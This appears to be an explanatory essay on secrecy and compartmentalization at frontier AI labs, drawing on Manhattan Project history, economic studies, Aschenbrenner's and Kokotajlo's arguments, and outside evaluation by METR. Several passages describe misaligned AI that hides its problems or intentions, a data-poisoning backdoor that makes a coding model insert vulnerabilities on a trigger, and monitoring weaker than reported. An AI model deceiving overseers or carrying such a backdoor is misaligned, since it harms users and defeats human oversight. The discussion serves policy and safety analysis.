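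In the second story, young soldiers ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing their purpose until Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb. He said they had solved three problems in the nine months before that and nine in the three months after, a ninefold gain in speed. But Feynman had also taken charge of the group, and it had learned to run several problems at once. He believed the briefing inspired the better methods, but he told the story about 30 years later and had no comparison group. The soldiers needed to know what their work was for, but not how to build a bomb. A lab can likewise explain a project's purpose without revealing its methods.

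Soviet spies still infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who took part in the open discussions at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist there, could supply only rough sketches of some parts. The contrast supports Groves's case for compartmentalization, since the spy with less access revealed less, though Fuchs also understood far more physics. But compartments are weaker against people whose jobs cross them. George Koval, a Soviet agent, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, which took him through much of the site.

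The historian David Holloway concluded that without espionage the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of 1949. On that estimate, espionage shortened the American lead by two or three years. Stricter compartments at Los Alamos might have preserved some of that lead, but might also have delayed the American bomb. Los Alamos is an imperfect guide for AI labs because Oppenheimer could allow free discussion behind a fence during a war, whereas an AI researcher in San Francisco goes home every evening and can join a competitor.

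### What economists have measured

During the same war, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 patent applications secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Daniel Gross, 2023) found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but that they also reduced later inventions that built on it. Companies shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift outlasted the war.

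The shift in patenting probably has little bearing on AI labs. Companies under a secrecy order could not get a patent or freely sell their invention, whereas a researcher in a compartment still draws a salary, and the lab still uses the technique. The loss of later inventions is more relevant, because compartments also hide techniques from people who might improve them. That loss could be smaller in a lab, because a compartment hides a technique from some of one company's staff, while a secrecy order hid an invention from a whole industry. It could also be larger, because those colleagues may be the people best placed to build on the technique.

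Secrecy between teams can also have a benefit. *Open disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015) describes a programming contest that Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran on a problem in computational biology. Some competitors could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, and others could not. Sharing helped competitors improve existing approaches efficiently but narrowed the range of ideas they tried. A lab with separate teams might therefore find a method that a single well-informed team would overlook. However, the contestants were competing for prizes, and a lab can get the same variety by assigning teams different approaches without hiding anything from them.

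### Aschenbrenner's 90% argument

In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should want security at AI labs even though it would slow them down. A 10% slowdown might hurt one lab competing with others, he wrote, but if every lab accepted it, the country would keep an advantage based on 90% of its current speed. If China instantly stole everything, the advantage would be zero. He called this a tragedy of the commons, in which each party's self-interest leaves everyone worse off.

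The commons problem may be worse than he described, because labs often find similar techniques and a foreign government may need to steal from only the least secure one. A lab that protects itself while the others don't bears the whole slowdown and may barely reduce what leaks abroad. AsiaOne reported that Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

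But labs also have a selfish reason to keep secrets, since leaks help their American competitors too. Anthropic and OpenAI both set up compartments though no law required it. That reason is enough to justify low-burden measures against poaching and gossip. It is less likely to justify level 5, whose main purpose is to stop a foreign state.

Aschenbrenner also argued that the government would eventually demand a crackdown, and that tightening security gradually would hurt less than doing it all at once. RAND found that secure buildings and clearance procedures can take years to set up, which supports his argument about timing.

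### Illustration C: when a 10% slowdown pays

In his comparison, Aschenbrenner assumes instant theft and doesn't say how fast a rival could move on its own. Suppose instead that a lab and a foreign rival start level, and that at full speed methods improve tenfold every two years. Without security, the rival copies everything three months later. Security slows the lab by 10% and stops all leaks, so the rival must rely on its own research.

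| After two years | Lab's methods | Rival's methods | Lab's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security, rival three months behind | 10 | 7.5 | 1.33 times |
| Security, rival at 70% of full speed | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.6 times |
| Security, rival at 80% of full speed | 7.9 | 6.3 | 1.26 times |

Security increases the lead if the rival, without the lab's secrets, would move at less than 77.5% of full speed. Against a faster rival, the lab does better over these two years by running at full speed and letting its secrets leak. The choice therefore depends on how fast the rival can rediscover those secrets independently. DeepSeek matched o1 quickly, which is a reason to take the last row seriously.

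A longer period favors security because the secured lab's lead keeps growing as long as the rival is slower, while the leaking lab's lead stays at three months. Even against a rival at 80% speed, the secured lab's lead passes 1.33 times after two and a half years.

The table also shows the commons problem. An American competitor that ignored security would reach 10 in two years, while the careful lab would reach 7.9.

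Real compartments won't stop every leak, but they can still preserve a lab's lead by delaying copying. If the rival alone would move at 70%, a lab that is 10% slower keeps the same 1.33 lead as long as copying takes three months and ten days instead of three months. Further delay increases the lead until copying becomes so slow that the rival does better on its own.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which was Aschenbrenner's example, not a measurement. If security stopped all leaks, it would still be worthwhile over two years if it slowed research by up to 17.5% against a rival at 70%, but only up to 7.5% against a rival at 80%. Level 2 probably slows research by less than either figure. Level 5, where Dr. Chen's one question occupies several administrators, researchers and security staff, could easily slow it by more than both.

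## Does compartmentalization weaken safety work and oversight?

Need-to-know rules limit how many people can leak a technique, but they can also limit how many can notice that a model is dangerous. Even so, some people defend secrecy on safety grounds.

Supporters of secrecy argue that it helps safety in two ways. First, it protects a leading lab's advantage. A lab that is far ahead can spend part of its lead testing and repairing a model before it builds a stronger one, while a lab with a rival a few weeks behind may skip that work. Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness*. Second, secrecy keeps dangerous methods from spreading. A technique that makes training ten times cheaper lets groups with a tenth of the budget train equally capable models, and some of those groups won't use safeguards.

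The first benefit depends on the leading lab slowing down. That lab may not know how far ahead it is, since its rivals keep their methods secret too.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, used to think openness was more dangerous than secrecy. He explained why he changed his mind in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025.

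He guessed that labs typically announced a new frontier ability three to nine months after they had it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. Tighter internal silos would make AGI easier to hide, and so would AI that does research, since fewer people would need to take part. Dean uses similar reasoning to forecast that staff access will shrink.

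Under compartmentalization, only a few teams, the leadership and security staff would know what the newest systems could do. A few dozen people would have to judge whether those systems were aligned, meaning they had the goals their makers intended. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read the reports and decide which warnings to take seriously and which fixes were too expensive. Kokotajlo expected a lab to tell the White House early, because a president who already knew about the project would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. But the White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each one might leak.

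He thought this group would probably end up with misaligned superhuman AI and not realize it. Some failures are easy to notice and fix, but others lead the system to hide the problem, and even one of those could be catastrophic in a system with wide permissions. If the AI were aligned, the same few people would control it. They could use it to seize power, or just to avoid punishment for reckless decisions they had made while developing it.

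*When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) describes companies' private internal development of AI as a serious threat to society.

### Illustration D: how many reviewers notice a flaw

The formula in Illustration B also applies to catching mistakes. Suppose each reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. With 1,000 reviewers, someone will almost certainly notice it, but with 50 the chance is about 40%. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 makes a leak much less likely, but it makes the flaw more likely to be missed than caught.

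Real reviewers are less useful than this because they tend to run the same tests and share the same assumptions. Outsiders may also know too little about a model to find much. If each has only a 0.05% chance of noticing the flaw, 1,000 outsiders do no better than 50 insiders. Kokotajlo's case for outside review is therefore strongest when outsiders can find problems by studying the model, without knowing how the lab trained it.

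### His compromise, and the objections

Kokotajlo had feared that openness would start a race, and that the winner would cut corners on safety or use AGI to seize power. He came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that a serious slowdown would take international agreement. He had also hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but came to believe that even they would be tempted to abuse it.

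Kokotajlo proposed a compromise between total secrecy and publishing everything. Once its models reached certain scores, a lab would publish its best internal results. It would also publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that its systems are safe enough, and let employees criticize it in public without approval. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the lab was using internally. The lab would keep the weights secure so that terrorists couldn't get them. Kokotajlo estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models, though he was less sure of his proposals than of the problem.

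He admitted that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but thought people exaggerated this downside. He argued that China would find out most of the information by spying, and that safety arguments wouldn't help China go faster. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew about even though it was hidden from Congress.

That answer doesn't work as well for other American companies, which can't spy as a state can. They may already be trying their hardest, but a published result could still show them which approach to pursue, as o1 did for reasoning models. If a disclosure saves a competitor two months, then at Amodei's estimated pace of a fourfold gain a year, the competitor gains a factor of about 1.26, roughly one small compute multiplier. A lab might reasonably accept that in return for thousands of extra reviewers, but a disclosure that pointed to a new approach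 could help competitors far more.

Access could also help people misuse a model. Monitoring reduces this risk, but researchers who test for dangerous abilities sometimes need a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and their work can look much like misuse. Another objection is that labs that guard their secrets well may also spend the most on safety, in which case openness would mainly help their more reckless competitors.

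### Which disclosures reveal methods?

A lab can tell the public a good deal about a model's abilities and risks without revealing how it trained the model, but some safety evidence is harder to separate from the training method.

| Disclosure | What a competitor could learn | Likely damage to algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of an unreleased model | That an ability is possible, and roughly when the lab achieved it | Small, unless the scores point to a new approach |
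| A safety case | How the lab tests, monitors and restricts the model | Usually small, larger if the argument depends on training details |
| Monitored access to the model | How it behaves, and perhaps enough answers to distill some abilities | Moderate, and smaller if the lab limits the number of questions |
| Measurements of research speed | Which kinds of work have sped up, and perhaps why | Potentially large |
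| The training recipe | The method itself | Complete |

The second row is the hardest to settle in advance. Suppose a lab argues that a model is safe because staff can read its written reasoning and spot bad intentions. Reviewers would want to know whether training had rewarded the model for reasoning that looked harmless, since that could teach it to hide its intentions. The lab would have to describe part of its training to answer them.

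Safety research can produce secrets. In the 2023 interview, Patel asked Amodei whether Anthropic was counting on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to make its models more capable. Amodei said it wasn't, but that such research could in principle help with capabilities, and "we might, for various reasons, not choose to talk about it". He didn't say this had happened. If Anthropic did withhold such research, it would keep a capability gain from competitors but also deny their safety teams a better way to inspect models. Amodei also said he was very glad that others were taking up interpretability, so Anthropic would have a reason to publish.

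### Do safety researchers know the secrets?

Amodei told Patel that safety and scaling were like "two snakes that are coiled with each other", because researchers learn which safety methods work by trying them on the most capable models. They can do much of this testing with access to the model alone. But to find out why a model learned to deceive its users, they may need to know what data it was trained on and what behavior its training rewarded.

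How much safety researchers could find out depends on how strict the compartments are. At RAND's level 3, a safety researcher outside a compartment might get a summary with the methods left out, as Dr. Chen did. At level 5, no one may join two top compartments, so no safety researcher could fully study how the techniques in both interact. A lab could make an exception for safety staff, but they would then know as much as its leaders and be as attractive to spies.

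Kokotajlo was predicting what labs would do, and he didn't report that any lab had refused to share secrets with its safety staff. Anthropic was open with its technical staff about its sabotage report, and OpenAI had a shared code repository, which suggests that access at both labs was fairly broad. But neither example shows whether safety staff knew the most closely guarded training methods.

Confidentiality rules also limit whom safety researchers can consult, as in Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI. The three people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were also safety researchers.

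### Compartments as a defense against sabotage

An insider can also change a model instead of leaking its secrets. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted coding model might write secure software for most people but insert subtle vulnerabilities whenever it recognized an American government project.

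Attackers can do this by poisoning the training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Labs filter their data, so an attacker benefits from knowing what the filters miss. In a scenario Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal several engineers' credentials and work out how a company's filters operate. They then flood public code collections with data that gets past the filters, and the company takes nine months to notice.

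Banerjee and Aarne propose separating the teams that filter training data, so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. An attacker who compromised one team would then know how to get past only some of the filters. The same separation could restrict AI agents working inside the lab, which matters because they count misaligned agents among the possible attackers.

If compartmentalization leaves nobody who understands the whole pipeline, a gap between two filters may go unnoticed. A saboteur in a small team also has fewer colleagues checking their work. Banerjee and Aarne want labs to keep auditable records of the data they use and its sources, but someone has to be able to read those records across all the teams. That person has to be exceptionally trustworthy, like the ten leaders in Illustration B.

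### What outside evaluators may publish

A lab can let outsiders see its secrets if they agree not to publish them. In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that findings could expose trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one lab could take its secrets to another. Another person told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

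*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose what to publish, but that it reviewed and signed off on reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removed secret details but didn't want to approve whole reports. The negotiators also discussed having lab staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. Such a ban would close off one route for leaks, but it would also make labs harder to compare.

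On October 15 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as training information, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the team to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

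METR's reviews show that evidence withheld from the public can change reviewers' judgment of a lab's safety measures. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, under older terms that let the company veto their review. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, so readers at least learned of that conclusion.

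Anthropic redacted much more when METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes METR's main conclusions but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. This fits the table above, since measurements of research speed are closer to a lab's methods than examples of a model misbehaving are.

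*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Estimates from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the assumptions, so the evidence that readers can't see matters a great deal.

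Brinsa also found that Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private. Its public August report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said this was probably too high, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

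Evaluators who see secrets have to keep them, and METR has compartments of its own. METR (2026) described six confidentiality levels and animal codenames for unreleased models, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. METR also tells staff to use only public information when commenting on labs. This protects the labs, but leaves some of the best-informed outsiders able to say little beyond what METR officially publishes. METR can still publish criticism. In May 2026, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026).

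Elected officials get less access than METR does. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's study of research speed. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A second evaluator with the same access could check that work without Anthropic publishing anything. The company already works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but has not said that either will repeat METR's study.
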